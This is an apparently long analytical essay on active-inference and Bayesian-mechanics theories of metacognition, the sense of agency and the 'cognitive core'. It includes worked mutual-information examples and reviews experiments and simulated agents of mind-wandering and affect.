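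$$I(\mu_1; a_1) = \mathbb E_{Q_{\mu_2}}\!\left[\ln \frac{Q_{\mu_1}(a_1)}{Q_{\mu_2}(a_1)}\right]$$

The formula for the joint distribution can express a dependence between $\mu_1$ and $a_1$ even though it is a product of two distributions. Such a product usually means the variables are independent, which would make the measure zero. But here the lower level's belief about action changes with $\mu_1$, so $Q_{\mu_1}(a_1)$ works as the probability of each action given $\mu_1$. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa also write $Q_{\mu_1}(a_1)$ as $P(a_1 \mid s_1)$. If we hold the sensory path $s_1$ fixed, the dependence and the sense of agency both disappear.

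Even on the favourable reading, the product describes how the lower level's *belief* about action varies with $\mu_1$, and such variation does not imply control. If we replace the actions with the external paths, the same construction yields a joint distribution over $\mu_1$ and the outside world, which Sandved-Smith and Da Costa offer as a candidate for the sense of separation from the world. In the five-variable chain, this distribution gives a mutual information of 0.26 nats between the lower state and the temperature of the fluid, but that is no reason to conclude that the cell feels in control of the temperature. The particle's beliefs do not include the theorist's distinction between actions and other variables.

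The argument also doesn't depend on the nested architecture. The higher paths of a passive metacognitive particle already exactly encode a joint belief about its actions and its lower paths, given the senses. If a joint belief is enough for a sense of agency, a second level with no control over the first would be enough too.

### Better self-knowledge, weaker agency

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa do not calculate the measure for any system. The Gaussian case below is an original calculation that treats $\mu_1$ and $a_1$ as single numbers. Suppose the higher level's belief about $\mu_1$ has variance $\sigma^2$, and the action equals $k\mu_1$ plus an error with variance $\tau^2$. To the higher level, the action then has a variance of $k^2\sigma^2 + \tau^2$. Learning $\mu_1$ would reduce this to $\tau^2$. The mutual information is half the logarithm of the ratio:

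$$I = \tfrac12 \ln\!\left(1 + \frac{k^2\sigma^2}{\tau^2}\right)$$

With $k = \tau = 1$, the measure is 0.35 nats when $\sigma^2 = 1$. It falls to 0.005 nats when the higher level's beliefs about the lower one are more precise ($\sigma^2 = 0.01$), and rises to 2.3 nats when they are very imprecise ($\sigma^2 = 100$). The link between internal state and action is the same in all three cases. By this measure, a pianist who knows exactly which chord is coming would feel less like the author of it than one who has little idea.

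In the noiseless particles for which Sandved-Smith and Da Costa introduce the measure, both variances can shrink to zero, because the inner senses may reveal $\mu_1$ completely and the outer senses may leave almost no uncertainty about the action. The mutual information then depends on which variance shrinks faster. It is 2.3 nats when $\sigma^2 = 0.0001$ and $\tau^2 = 0.000001$, and 0.005 nats when the two values are swapped. If both variances are exactly zero, the joint distribution is a single point and the mutual information is zero, so a particle with perfect knowledge of its internal paths and its actions would have no sense of agency.

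Mutual information is also symmetric, so it cannot show which variable is the cause. When $\sigma^2 = k = \tau = 1$ and $\mu_1$ has a mean of zero, the joint distribution would be the same if an experimenter instead moved the person's arm by amounts with variance 2, and the person's internal state equalled half of each movement plus an error with variance 1/2. The mutual information would therefore still be 0.35 nats.

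People do respond differently in these two situations. *Sense of Agency* (Haggard, 2026) describes an experiment in which pressing a key produced a tone a quarter of a second later. Participants watched a rotating clock hand and judged when each event happened. They placed the keypress slightly too late and the tone slightly too early, so the interval seemed shorter than it was. This compression, called intentional binding, was absent when their movements were passive.

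### How empowerment avoids the problem

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa describe their measure as a metacognitive version of empowerment, which Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv introduced in 2005 to measure how much control an agent has. Empowerment is the largest mutual information an agent could create between its actions and its later sensations, over all the ways it could choose those actions. A joystick that reliably moves a cursor in four directions gives an empowerment of $\ln 4$, or about 1.4 nats, while a jammed joystick gives zero. Friston and colleagues describe empowerment as keeping options open.

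The calculation covers every action the agent could take, so the agent's certainty about its next action doesn't affect the result. It also has a direction, because it measures how sensations change when the agent varies the action. The agency measure loses both advantages by using the particle's present uncertainty about $\mu_1$ instead of the range of values $\mu_1$ could take. One repair would be to measure how much the particle believes its action would change if $\mu_1$ were different. The pianist's foreknowledge of the chord would then not lower the score, and the passive arm would score zero.

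It is better to use what the agent believes about its control than its actual control, since a sense of agency can be wrong. Haggard mentions patients with anarchic hand syndrome, who experience their own hand's movements towards nearby objects as involuntary, and patients with psychosis who feel that their thoughts control events they do not influence.

But the measure also differs from empowerment in that it concerns the link from internal paths to actions, rather than the link from actions to sensations. A gambler who believes that a special flick of the wrist decides how the dice fall is right about what causes the flick but wrong about its effect on the dice. For Haggard, the sense of agency includes both the feeling of controlling an action and the feeling of influencing outside events through it, but the measure covers only the action.

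### Predicting the consequences of movement

The standard psychological account of how people know they are acting is the comparator model. When the brain sends a command to the muscles, it also sends a copy, called an efference copy, to an internal model that predicts what the movement will feel and look like. The brain then subtracts the actual feedback from the prediction. If nothing is left over, the person feels that the movement was their own. The idea goes back to Hermann von Helmholtz, who used it to explain why the world seems to stay still when the eyes move.

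A comparator has information that the fish lacks, since the efference copy comes from inside the system. But it only needs to compare a predicted hand position with an observed one, which doesn't require a probability distribution over the parameters of a belief. If such a mechanism can produce a sense of agency, that sense doesn't require metacognition as Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define it.

Haggard raises two difficulties for the comparator. A perfect match produces no error signal, and it isn't clear how the absence of a signal could produce a positive experience. People also seem to infer some of their agency after acting. When a tone usually followed a keypress, participants' judgments of when they pressed the key shifted towards the time of the tone even on trials without one, which suggests prediction. When the tone was less likely, the judgments shifted only if it came, which suggests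 reconstruction. Reconstruction may be ordinary reasoning about causes, applied to oneself, so it doesn't obviously require second-order beliefs either.

Others do treat the feeling as metacognitive. Glenn Carruthers, in *A Metacognitive Model of the Feeling of Agency over Bodily Actions*, proposes that it comes from monitoring two cues: how smoothly an action goes, which the comparator's output indicates, and whether the outcome fits the prior intention. (Glenn Carruthers is not the Carruthers who doubts that monkeys have metacognition.)

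Constant, Salomon and Filevich, in *Judgments of agency are affected by sensory noise without recruiting metacognitive processing*, tested whether ratings of agency involve a second-order estimate of noise. Participants moved a finger out of sight while a virtual hand on a screen copied the movement immediately or up to 200 milliseconds late, under bright or dim lighting, and they rated their agency from 1 to 6. A delay of 200 milliseconds lowered the ratings by about two points in bright light but only 1.2 points in dim light.

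The smaller drop has two possible explanations. In a second-order model, people estimate how noisy their own perception is and give more cautious ratings when it is noisy. In a first-order model, they compare each dim trial only with other dim trials and stretch the scale to fit, which takes no estimate of noise. The first-order model fitted better for 38 of the 40 participants. In a separate task, participants chose which of two movements they had controlled more and rated their confidence in the choice. The second-order model fitted these confidence ratings better overall, and for 24 of the 40 participants individually. Constant and colleagues conclude that people use metacognition to assess a judgment about agency, but not to make one.

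This counts against the suggestion by Friston and colleagues that creatures aware of their own agency need beliefs about precision. It is weaker evidence against Sandved-Smith and Da Costa, for whom a belief about the mean of a lower-level belief would also be metacognitive. The obvious change of lighting may also have encouraged people to treat bright and dim trials separately. As noted in the reviews published with *Judgments of agency*, even the second-order model's noise estimate could be a first-order belief about the outside world, such as "it is dark in there".

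Other recent experiments also measure confidence separately from the judgment of agency. Veillette, Ho and Nusbaum tested 195 people on how readily they classified stimuli as self-caused and how well they monitored those classifications. In *Comparing Metacognitive Representations of Bodily and External Agency* (2025), Charalampaki, Maurer and colleagues had 40 people throw a virtual ball on a rope at a target. Each trial had two throws, and the experimenters altered either the visible movement or the ball's flight in one of them. Participants picked the throw they felt more in control of, then rated their confidence. On average, they monitored their judgments about the movement and the ball about equally efficiently. But in an exploratory analysis, people who were sensitive to their errors about the movement were not reliably sensitive to their errors about the ball. Charalampaki and colleagues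 cautiously suggest that the two kinds of agency depend on distinct processes. If so, a single measure of the link between internal states and actions would miss one of them.

### Which square is mine?

Sandved-Smith and Da Costa predict that their measure will correlate with behaviour in the squares task. In *The effect of uncertainty on prediction error in the action perception loop*, Perrykkad, Lawson and colleagues (2021) used a version with eight squares on a screen and a computer mouse hidden in a box. All the squares started and stopped moving with the mouse. One followed the mouse's direction, while the others moved at angles to it that changed five times during the trial. After 15 seconds, participants named the square they controlled, or answered that they controlled none, which was true in one trial out of nine. The squares also jittered, by an amount that varied within each trial.

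The 40 participants were right 81% of the time, and about 10 percentage points more often when the jitter was small. They tested their guesses actively, making an average of 35 turns with the mouse and looking from one square to another 42 times per trial. Perrykkad and colleagues took the square a person was looking at as that person's current hypothesis. As a stand-in for prediction error, they measured how far that square was from where it would have been if it had followed the mouse.

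This error rose before people looked away to another square and fell afterwards. Over the whole trial, its trend was more favourable when people went on to report control, whether or not they were right, but it fell on average only when they reported control correctly. Perrykkad and colleagues argue that the comparator model, which is based on the overall mismatch in retrospect, cannot explain why people drop one hypothesis and try another. In their view, people discover what they control by acting to reduce prediction error.

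Nobody appears to have tested the prediction about the squares task. The data from 2021 are freely available, but they include only mouse movements, eye movements and answers. To calculate the measure, researchers would also need a model of each participant's internal paths and of the participant's beliefs about those paths. They would have to decide what counts as the action. If it is the movement of the hand, participants control it in every trial, so there is no obvious reason for the measure to vary with their answers. If it is the movement of a square, the measure includes part of the outside world.

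A correlation alone would not be very informative. More jitter increases $\tau^2$, which lowers the measure, but almost any theory predicts that people find it harder to identify a square that jitters more. A better test would vary how well people know their own next move. Participants could trace a memorised shape in some trials and improvise in others. If memorising the shape reduces $\sigma^2$, the measure predicts a weaker sense of agency for the memorised shape, whereas the comparator model gives no reason to expect this.

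Brain-machine interfaces may suit the measure better, because they let experimenters alter the link between neural activity and movement. In *Pre-movement sensorimotor oscillations shape the sense of agency by gating cortical connectivity*, Bertoni, Noel and colleagues (2025) studied a tetraplegic person whose interface decoded motor cortex activity to restore hand function. They manipulated the relation between the person's intentions and actions, and found that the phase of a brain rhythm just before each movement predicted whether the person felt responsible for it. A similar set-up could vary $k$ and $\tau$ directly and compare the measure with the person's reports.

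### Agents that do not know what they did

*Active inference for action-unaware agents* (2025) compares simulated agents that resemble the fish with agents that remember their actions. Both kinds plan by scoring possible sequences of actions. An action-aware agent knows what it has done so far, so it only has to compare possible future actions. An action-unaware agent must first infer from its observations which sequence it has probably been following, and then decide whether to continue it. Motor control researchers have a corresponding dispute over whether the brain needs efference copies, which are internal copies of its motor commands.

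In a T-shaped maze, ten action-aware and ten action-unaware agents each had 100 attempts to learn the way to a goal in the left arm, choosing among 64 sequences of three moves. The action-aware agents all succeeded from the 33rd attempt onwards, apart from a few lapses, and the action-unaware agents from the 36th, though the action-unaware agents made slightly more mistakes overall. In a three-by-three grid with 256 sequences, all ten action-aware agents first succeeded together on the 37th attempt, and all ten action-unaware agents on the 38th. Both groups then became less reliable, with larger drops in success among the action-unaware agents. Past actions were fairly easy to infer in these mazes because the agents could see which tile they were on and each move had a fixed effect.

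Neither kind of agent has a sense of agency as Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define it. An action-aware agent has an exact record of turning left, but its model doesn't represent the turn as a product of its own planning. Both kinds learn how each action changes their position, and they hold probability distributions over the parameters of that knowledge. These parameters describe the maze, as a coin's bias describes the coin, so the distributions need not be beliefs about beliefs. An agent can therefore know what it is doing and what its actions bring about with first-order beliefs alone. It needs beliefs about its internal states only to know that those states produce its actions. If those states encode beliefs, as they do in Bayesian mechanics, this knowledge is metacognitive by definition.

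People also feel that they produce their own thoughts, and some people with psychosis lose this feeling. According to *An integral forward model of agency experience in thought and action* (2025), the comparator model originally explained agency over thoughts and over bodily actions in the same way, but researchers have since rejected the unified version. In *A metacognitive model of the sense of agency over thoughts*, Carruthers proposes that the feeling comes from monitoring the representations people use when they intentionally inhibit a thought.

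A nested particle has no such feeling about its mental actions, because they come from the higher paths $\mu_2$ and it has no beliefs about $\mu_2$. By Sandved-Smith and Da Costa's own argument, it could recognise that it moves its body but not that it directs its attention. It would need a third level to recognise that, and it could not then recognise that level's actions as its own.

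## Can a system have beliefs about all of its own beliefs?

A third level could track the higher paths $\mu_2$ of a two-level particle, but nothing would then track the third level. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa allow any number of nested levels. They conjecture that every such system still has a "cognitive core", an innermost set of paths about which it has no beliefs.

### Adding more levels

Each new particle sits inside the last and has its own senses $s_n$, actions $a_n$ and internal paths $\mu_n$. The paths $\mu_1$ encode a belief about the world, $\mu_2$ a belief about $\mu_1$, and so on up to $\mu_N$, which are both the highest and the innermost. Multiplying these beliefs gives a single joint distribution:

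$$Q_{\mu_N}(\eta, \mu_1, \dots, \mu_{N-1}) = Q_{\mu_1}(\eta)\prod_{n=2}^{N} Q_{\mu_n}(\mu_{n-1})$$

With three levels, the right-hand side is $Q_{\mu_1}(\eta)\,Q_{\mu_2}(\mu_1)\,Q_{\mu_3}(\mu_2)$. The innermost paths, $\mu_3$, encode a distribution over $\mu_2$, each possible $\mu_2$ encodes a distribution over $\mu_1$, and each possible $\mu_1$ encodes a distribution over the world. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa attribute the whole product to the core.

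Extending the five-variable chain shows what can go wrong with this product. Add a third blanket $b_3$ and a third internal state $\mu_3$, linked to their neighbours in the same way as the others. The formulas for Gaussian steady states then give these beliefs, with variances as the second entries:

$$Q_{\mu_1}(\eta)=\mathcal N\big(\tfrac35\mu_1,\tfrac12\big),\quad Q_{\mu_2}(\mu_1)=\mathcal N\big(\mu_2,\tfrac34\big),\quad Q_{\mu_3}(\mu_2)=\mathcal N\big(\tfrac53\mu_3,\tfrac56\big)$$

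If $\mu_3 = 1$, the product puts the fluid 1 degree above its normal temperature, give or take 1.03. But the innermost blanket for which $\mu_3 = 1$ is the most likely state supports an estimate of only 0.33 degrees, give or take 0.91. In an $N$-level chain of this kind, the product still gives 1 degree when $\mu_N = 1$, while the correct estimate is $1/N$ degrees. The product includes each level's belief without correcting its errors, so the errors accumulate with depth. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define the core's joint belief as this product rather than deriving it from the innermost blanket.

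Passive metacognition, in which the higher paths encode beliefs about the lower ones through shared senses, avoids the problem. It extends to $N$ levels, where the highest paths encode the correct posterior over the world, the particle's actions and all the lower paths together, but these beliefs remain partial.

### Why the levels stop

Nothing in the construction limits $N$, the number of levels. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa use the free energy principle to argue for a limit. Free energy is complexity minus accuracy, and they argue that each further level adds beliefs and therefore complexity. The level must improve predictions enough to offset the added complexity, so they conclude that the number of levels stays finite.

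The complexity a level adds depends on how far its belief moves from its prior. Whyte, Corcoran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Minimal Theory of Consciousness Implicit in Active Inference*, describe complexity as a penalty on large changes of belief. In the five-variable chain, the second level adds 0.35 nats on average when $\mu_2$ is at its most likely value, because the inner blanket halves the variance of $\mu_1$. A level whose belief never moved from its prior would add no complexity, so the argument does not rule out such levels.

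Infinitely many levels of beliefs about beliefs could be useful, even if each level adds complexity. Suppose that successive levels add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 nats of complexity and so on, and that each improves accuracy by twice the complexity it adds. Every level is then worth having, and together they add only 1 nat of complexity. To guarantee a finite number of useful levels, we need a minimum complexity per level and a maximum total gain in accuracy. For example, if each level added at least 0.1 nats of complexity and the total gain in accuracy were at most 2 nats, no more than 20 levels could improve accuracy by as much as they added complexity. Both conditions are plausible for a brain, but they are extra assumptions.

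It is also unclear which predictions should improve. The second level predicts what happens at the second boundary, which does not exist without that level. A fair comparison of systems with and without the second level needs the same data for both, presumably from the particle's outer senses. The free energy lemma ranks the internal states of a system whose structure is already fixed, so it does not make this comparison. In a 2012 dialogue with Thornton and Clark, Friston separates perception from changes to an organism's architecture, which he attributes to development and evolution. The argument about levels concerns these changes in architecture. It gives a reason to expect that useless levels that burden the system will tend to disappear, but it does not prove that the number of levels is finite.

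Physical size gives a simpler limit. Each level needs at least one sensory, one active and one internal variable, so a particle with 300 variables has at most 100 levels. Friston makes a similar argument in the dialogue. My model of you includes your model of me, which includes my model of you, but a finite brain can follow only a finite number of these steps. He concludes that he can never conceive of what it is like to be him, because that would take "the number of recursions I can physically entertain, plus one". Friston says he mentions this partly to amuse the others, but Sandved-Smith and Da Costa quote it as an elegant expression of the core.

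### Is the core really out of reach?

If the levels form a line and the line ends, there is a last level with nothing beyond it. But this does not mean that no other part of the system has a belief about it. The extended chain reads the same from either end, so its middle internal state encodes a belief about the innermost one:

$$Q_{\mu_2}(\mu_3) = \mathcal N\big(\tfrac35\mu_2,\ \tfrac12\big)$$

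To ensure that a system has no beliefs about its core, we have to stipulate that only inner paths can have beliefs about outer ones. Nelson and Narens made a similar stipulation when they excluded systems that model each other, and it may fit the ordinary idea of monitoring. The core's isolation then follows from the definition of metacognition, and two groups of neurons that monitored each other would have no core.

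*A beautiful loop* (Laukkonen, Friston and Chandaria, 2025) presents a different theory, with three conditions for consciousness. One is a loop of this general kind, the recurrent sharing of beliefs throughout the system. A "hyper-model" encodes and controls how much weight every layer of inference receives. According to the paper, the system's world model thereby contains the knowledge that it exists. But the system need not have any beliefs about the hyper-model's own parameters, so sharing beliefs widely does not by itself remove the core.

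The core most closely resembles the "irreducible" Markov blanket that Ramstead, Albarracin and colleagues (2023) describe in *The inner screen model of consciousness*. They treat the brain as nested boundaries, or screens, each of which carries all the information that one side can get about the other. The interior behind the innermost screen is too densely connected for another blanket to divide it. Ramstead and colleagues suggest that the active states of this screen are brainstem cells that release neuromodulators, and that the interior corresponds to a global workspace, a hub that makes information available across the brain.

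No part of the interior has a boundary of its own, so no part of it can be the target of a mental action. Ramstead and colleagues infer that conscious experience must be transparent, meaning that people see the world through it without noticing that it is a representation. Their limit therefore concerns control, whereas the cognitive core is a limit on monitoring. Their limit also depends on scale, because they call the interior irreducible only "at the scale in question" and give single neurons blankets too. A researcher who recorded individual neurons might find boundaries inside what had looked like the core.

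The core can also leave evidence about itself. In the inner screen model, this innermost level has to store its memories by acting on the levels below, as people do when they write a sentence and read it later. The philosopher Gilbert Ryle pointed out in 1949 that a comment on one's own activity can never be about itself, although the next comment can be about the previous one. Similarly, a core could form beliefs about what it had just done from the traces it left on lower levels. These beliefs would always lag slightly behind its current activity, but the core could form them about any given moment in its past.

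### A limit at every boundary

In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) derive a much broader limit from quantum information theory. They assume that a finite system and its environment are not entangled, so each has its own state. The holographic principle, which comes from black hole physics, then limits the information each can get about the other to what fits on their shared boundary. *Minimal physicalism as a scale-free substrate for cognition and consciousness* (2021) describes the two sides as taking turns, with one setting a row of quantum bits and the other reading them.

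Raw bits mean nothing without a standard of comparison, such as the metre rule that turns a reading into a length. Fields and colleagues call such a physical standard a quantum reference frame. A frame that reads $m$ bits needs more than $m$ bits of internal machinery. For a simple decision tree, the machinery grows as $m^2\log_2 m$, so reading ten times as many bits takes more than a hundred times as much machinery.

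The theorem follows in four steps:

1. A frame reads too few bits to observe all of its own machinery, so it cannot determine its own size or everything it would do with every possible input.
2. A second frame in the same system cannot do this for the first, because it does not have access to all the bits that the first one reads.
3. No system can do it for the frames of another system, since their machinery lies behind a boundary.
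4. If a system has two separable parts, each belongs to the other's environment, so neither part can determine the other's frames.

Edward Moore proved the classical version of this result in 1956, showing that no finite series of tests can establish everything a black box does. For example, a vending machine that has served tea a thousand times may serve coffee next. Fields and colleagues show as a corollary that adding higher levels cannot make a system's model of itself complete.

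Sandved-Smith and Da Costa cite the theorem as a demonstration of the limit that creates the core, the innermost level of their particles. But the theorem is much more restrictive than that limit. In their particles, everything except the core can be the target of comprehensive beliefs, whereas according to Fields and colleagues, no part of a system can completely determine what any other part does.

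The two claims are compatible because they concern different kinds of knowledge. In the five-variable chain, for example, $\mu_2$ encodes a distribution over the values of $\mu_1$ but not the rule that turns those values into beliefs about temperature. Fields and colleagues conclude that no observer can deduce its own semantics. A system might therefore have a belief about each of its belief-carrying states and still be unable to work out what they mean.

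Fields and colleagues go too far when they also conclude that self-knowledge is fundamentally "confabulatory". The theorem rules out complete self-knowledge acquired by observation, but a traveller can correctly judge a memory to be vague without knowing everything the brain would do in every situation. The theorem also allows a system to hold a correct fact about itself that it did not discover by observation. For example, a system with 1,000 internal bits could store the number 1,000 in 10 of them. Fields and colleagues themselves accept that systems can model their own parts and use those models to influence the parts.

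### One experience or several?

People with beliefs at several levels do not seem to have a separate stream of experience for each. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa suggest that the core explains this, because its joint belief covers the world and every lower level and so has the structure of one unified experience. They add that the innermost boundary captures all the information on the boundaries further out.

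This last claim is false in a noisy particle. In the extended chain, the outermost blanket carries 0.28 nats of information about the temperature, the middle one 0.08 and the innermost 0.02. Without noise, the chain need not lose any information, as long as each level's senses respond differently to every possible path of the level below.

A joint distribution is also too easy to construct. The traveller has a belief about the departure time, and the friend on the phone has a belief about what the traveller believes. Multiplying the two gives a distribution of the same form as the core's, yet nobody would conclude that the traveller and the friend share an experience. The core must differ from them in some physical way that the product does not specify.

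If the core had the unified belief, the experience might seem to belong to the core and not to the person. Ramstead and colleagues face the same objection, since they describe their innermost screen, half seriously, as a kind of homunculus. They reply that the innermost blanket constitutes consciousness, while the nested structure around it makes such a blanket possible. This explains why a core needs a brain, but not why the experience belongs to the whole person. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* (Fields, Albarracin and colleagues, 2025) raises a similar problem for any theory with inner screens. If experience lies on two or more boundaries, something has to make it the experience of one system and not of several smaller ones.

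### Feeling separate from the world

Some contemplative practices, such as Mahamudra in Tibetan Buddhism, investigate the impression of looking at things "over there" from somewhere "in here". Sandved-Smith and Da Costa propose that this impression is the joint belief about internal and external paths. They argue that the joint belief must encode the separation between inside and outside, because the Markov blanket makes the two conditionally independent.

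But the independence holds only once the blanket is known, and the joint belief leaves the blanket out. In the five-variable chain, $\mu_1$ correlates with the temperature under this belief, so the belief encodes a connection. A better candidate would be a belief about the inside, the outside and the blanket together, in which the correlation disappears for any given state of the blanket. Even then, a system could encode that pattern without feeling separate from anything, just as a weather model can treat two cities as independent without having a sense of distance.

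Sandved-Smith and Da Costa also suggest that particles without metacognition might have "pre-dual" experience, with no sense of separation or agency, and that duality emerges with beliefs about beliefs. *A Computational Model of Minimal Phenomenal Experience (MPE)* concerns a state, reported by meditators, that combines awareness of awareness with the absence of a self or a point of view. If such states occur, metacognition is not enough to produce a sense of separation. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa allow for such states, since they expect Bayesian mechanics to be able to describe "non-dual" experience too.

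### Do encoded beliefs correspond to experience?

These suggestions assume that experience corresponds to the beliefs that internal states encode, an assumption that is not part of Bayesian mechanics. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa state it as a condition and acknowledge that it is under debate. Without restrictions, it would imply that the mercury in a thermometer has experience.

Whyte and colleagues accept a weaker version, in which the contents of experience cannot change unless some encoded belief changes, but beliefs can change without affecting experience. They also hold that a creature could act by active inference without being conscious at all. For them, a human belief is conscious if it can inform a choice between alternatives, such as reporting whether a stimulus was present, and if it is precise enough and changes at the right speed. In their models, the deepest levels change too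 slowly to match what people perceive, so they place conscious access where continuous sensory estimates turn into discrete alternatives. Depth in these models means a longer timescale, which a nested particle's core need not have. But if the core did change slowly, its beliefs would be poor candidates for perceptual experience.

Others who start from the free energy principle give different accounts of consciousness. *How do inner screens enable imaginative experience?* associates experience with the information on a system's boundaries, but denies that the principle is a theory of consciousness. *Consciousness in active inference* ties consciousness to a system's estimates, across several timescales, of how well its actions are turning out. Solms, in *The Hard Problem of Consciousness and the Free Energy Principle*, traces it to the dynamics of free energy and uncertainty in the brainstem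 nuclei that keep the body's internal conditions stable. Integrated information theory identifies consciousness with the way a system's parts causally constrain one another, so it rejects the premise that consciousness depends on what their states encode about the outside world.

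## What have working models of second-order beliefs shown?

A programmer can give a simulated agent second-order beliefs and see what difference they make. Sandved-Smith and Da Costa draw on two such simulations from 2021. In one, an agent loses track of a series of sounds and can notice that it has done so. In the other, an agent keeps an estimate of how far to trust its own plans. Newer models use neural networks that learn much of what the earlier programmers wrote by hand, but they leave out some of what made the earlier agents metacognitive.

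### Attention as precision

Both 2021 simulations describe the world as a set of hidden states that change in discrete steps. A likelihood matrix gives the probability of each observation in each state, and a transition matrix gives the probability of each next state. Modellers represent attention by the sharpness of the likelihood. A common method is to raise each probability to a power $\gamma$, the precision, and rescale the results so that they add up to 1:

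$$P_\gamma(o \mid s) = \frac{P(o \mid s)^\gamma}{\sum_{o'} P(o' \mid s)^\gamma}$$

The following numbers are an original example. An agent listens to a series of tones, one in five of which is an oddball with a different pitch. A tone sounds like what it is 75% of the time. If the agent is attentive and $\gamma = 2$, the 75% becomes 90%. If it is distracted and $\gamma = 0.5$, the 75% becomes 63%. When the agent hears what sounds like an oddball, Bayes' rule gives the probability that it really is one:

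$$\text{attentive: } \frac{0.2 \times 0.90}{0.2 \times 0.90 + 0.8 \times 0.10} = 0.69, \qquad \text{distracted: } \frac{0.2 \times 0.63}{0.2 \times 0.63 + 0.8 \times 0.37} = 0.30$$

The same sound convinces the attentive agent that it has probably heard an oddball, while the distracted agent treats it as a likely mistake.

Precision accounts for some findings about attention rather well. When each eye is shown a different picture, people usually see one at a time, and the two alternate. Whyte and colleagues review a 2019 model of this effect by Parr, Corcoran and others, in which attending to one picture raises the precision of the evidence for it. The agent grows less certain about the other picture, until it would learn more by switching attention. The model explains why the alternation slows down when people have to attend to something else.

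Researchers have also fitted such models to people's behaviour. In one task that Whyte and colleagues describe, participants tapped along with their own heartbeat. When they held their breath, the model's estimate of the precision they gave to bodily signals rose in healthy participants but not in patients with various psychiatric disorders. A preregistered study later found the same difference.

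Neither finding requires a second-order belief. A brain could turn precision up or down much as a pupil widens in the dark, without any state that represents how precise its evidence is.

### Noticing that the mind has wandered

Sandved-Smith and colleagues add that representation. Their agent has three levels:

- **Perception** infers which tone is playing.
- **Attention** infers whether the agent is focused or distracted. This state sets the precision of the likelihood that perception uses.
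- **Meta-awareness** is either high or low. It sets the precision of the likelihood that the attention level uses, and so determines how clearly the evidence reveals where the agent's attention is.

*Designing explainable artificial intelligence with active inference* (2023) describes the same architecture, in which the attention level takes the perception level's conclusions as its data.

The cycle of focus, mind-wandering and noticing comes from how these levels interact. The agent has a preference for being focused, which represents the instruction to concentrate on the tones. But its transition matrix is imprecise, so it occasionally slips into the distracted state, and the precision of its perception falls. At first the agent still assigns a high probability to being focused, so it doesn't try to refocus. Once the evidence of distraction is strong enough, it selects the mental action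 of refocusing, and the cycle starts again.

The earlier arithmetic also shows why meta-awareness matters. Suppose the agent initially assigns a probability of 0.2 to being distracted, and signs of distraction are reliable 75% of the time. With a precision of 2 (high meta-awareness), a single sign raises the probability to 0.69. With a precision of 0.5 (low meta-awareness), one sign raises it to only 0.30, a second to 0.43 and a third to 0.57. An agent that refocuses when this probability exceeds 0.5 therefore needs one sign if its meta-awareness is high and three if it is low.

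In the published simulation, the agent stayed distracted longer when its meta-awareness was low, and noticed the lapse only when it heard an unexpected tone (an "oddball"). According to Whyte and colleagues, the tone produced a large prediction error, which forced the agent to revise its beliefs at every level. They connect this with the finding that people's minds wander more when a task demands little of their perception.

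The agent's belief about its attention comes close to a second-order belief as Sandved-Smith and Da Costa define it. Each attentional state corresponds to a precision, so a probability of 0.69 for "distracted" is also a probability of 0.69 for a particular precision. This precision belongs to the likelihood the agent uses to form its belief about the tone, not to the belief itself, but for a given prior and sound, the precision determines the belief. Refocusing also changes a parameter at a lower level, as the formal definition of mental action requires.

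In *Modeling autonomous shifts between focus state and mind-wandering*, Oyama, Matsumoto and Tani (2025) point out that they switched the level called meta-awareness from high to low by hand. The simulation therefore shows how an agent behaves when its evidence about its own attention gets worse, but not how it could discover that its awareness is poor.

People probably don't always have to notice a lapse before they recover from it, either. Oyama and colleagues describe a study by Zukosky and Wang, who interrupted people at random moments to ask whether they were on task. If people drifted off once and stayed away until they noticed, they should have been less likely to be on task as an episode went on. Zukosky and Wang found no such decline. They suggested that attention wanders and returns several times before the person notices.

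Kavi and colleagues allow for this in their simulated meditator by separating recognition that attention has left the breath from the return of attention to it. The model computes a probability that attention has left the breath, and recognition occurs when this probability is at least 0.5 and a separate monitoring signal is above its resting level. Attention can return without recognition, and recognition can begin while the distraction continues, as when people realise that they are daydreaming and carry on for a moment. If Zukosky and Wang are right, at least part of the cycle that Sandved-Smith and colleagues set out to explain needs no second-order belief.

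### Confidence that works like mood

Hesp, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Deeply Felt Affect*, apply the same approach to plans. In active inference, an agent scores each plan $\pi$ by its expected free energy $G_\pi$, which is lower for plans that promise preferred or informative outcomes. Before new observations come in, the probability of each plan is

$$P(\pi) \propto \exp(-\gamma\, G_\pi)$$

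Here $\gamma$ is the agent's confidence in its model of what its actions will bring about. For two plans that score 2 and 3, the better plan gets a probability of 73% when $\gamma = 1$ and 95% when $\gamma = 3$. When $\gamma = 0.25$, it gets only 56%, so the agent chooses almost at random unless habit favors one of the plans.

New observations then change these probabilities. Suppose $\gamma = 1$ and the observations raise the better plan's probability from 73% to 90%. The average score falls from 2.27 to 2.10, an improvement of 0.17. If the observations instead lower that probability to 50%, the average score rises to 2.50, which is 0.23 worse. Hesp and colleagues call this improvement or worsening "affective charge".

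A higher level treats the charge as evidence about valence, the pleasant or unpleasant quality of a feeling. Positive charge makes the positive valence state more likely, and that state makes the agent expect a higher $\gamma$. In *The Role of Valence and Meta-awareness in Mirror Self-recognition* (2022), which reuses this design, the agent's valence rises if it could rely on its action model in one trial, so it starts the next trial with more confidence. Valence thus acts like a mood, since it outlasts the events that caused it and affects how the agent approaches new ones.

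Whyte and colleagues report that this second level improved performance in a reversal learning task, where the rewarded choice changes without warning. This is probably because a fixed $\gamma$ is either too low while the agent's model works or too high once it stops working. An agent that can lower its confidence after a run of failures gives up an outdated plan sooner.

This is good evidence that estimating one's own confidence can be useful. The link to mood is weaker, because the model captures the satisfaction of knowing what to do better than it captures feeling good or bad in general. If we add 10 to the score of every plan, the affective charge stays the same, because both averages rise by 10. An agent that becomes surer which of two terrible options is less bad would then have the same affective charge as one choosing between two treats.

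Sandved-Smith and Da Costa cite Hesp's agent as a simulated passive metacognitive particle, but it doesn't fit their definition, under which the two levels affect each other only through their shared outer boundary. In Hesp's agent, the valence level receives the affective charge directly from the level below, and its state directly affects $\gamma$ in return. Perhaps the downward influence is excusable, since their own example of a passive particle has one too. The upward influence is a bigger problem, because their derivation assumes there is no direct upward link.

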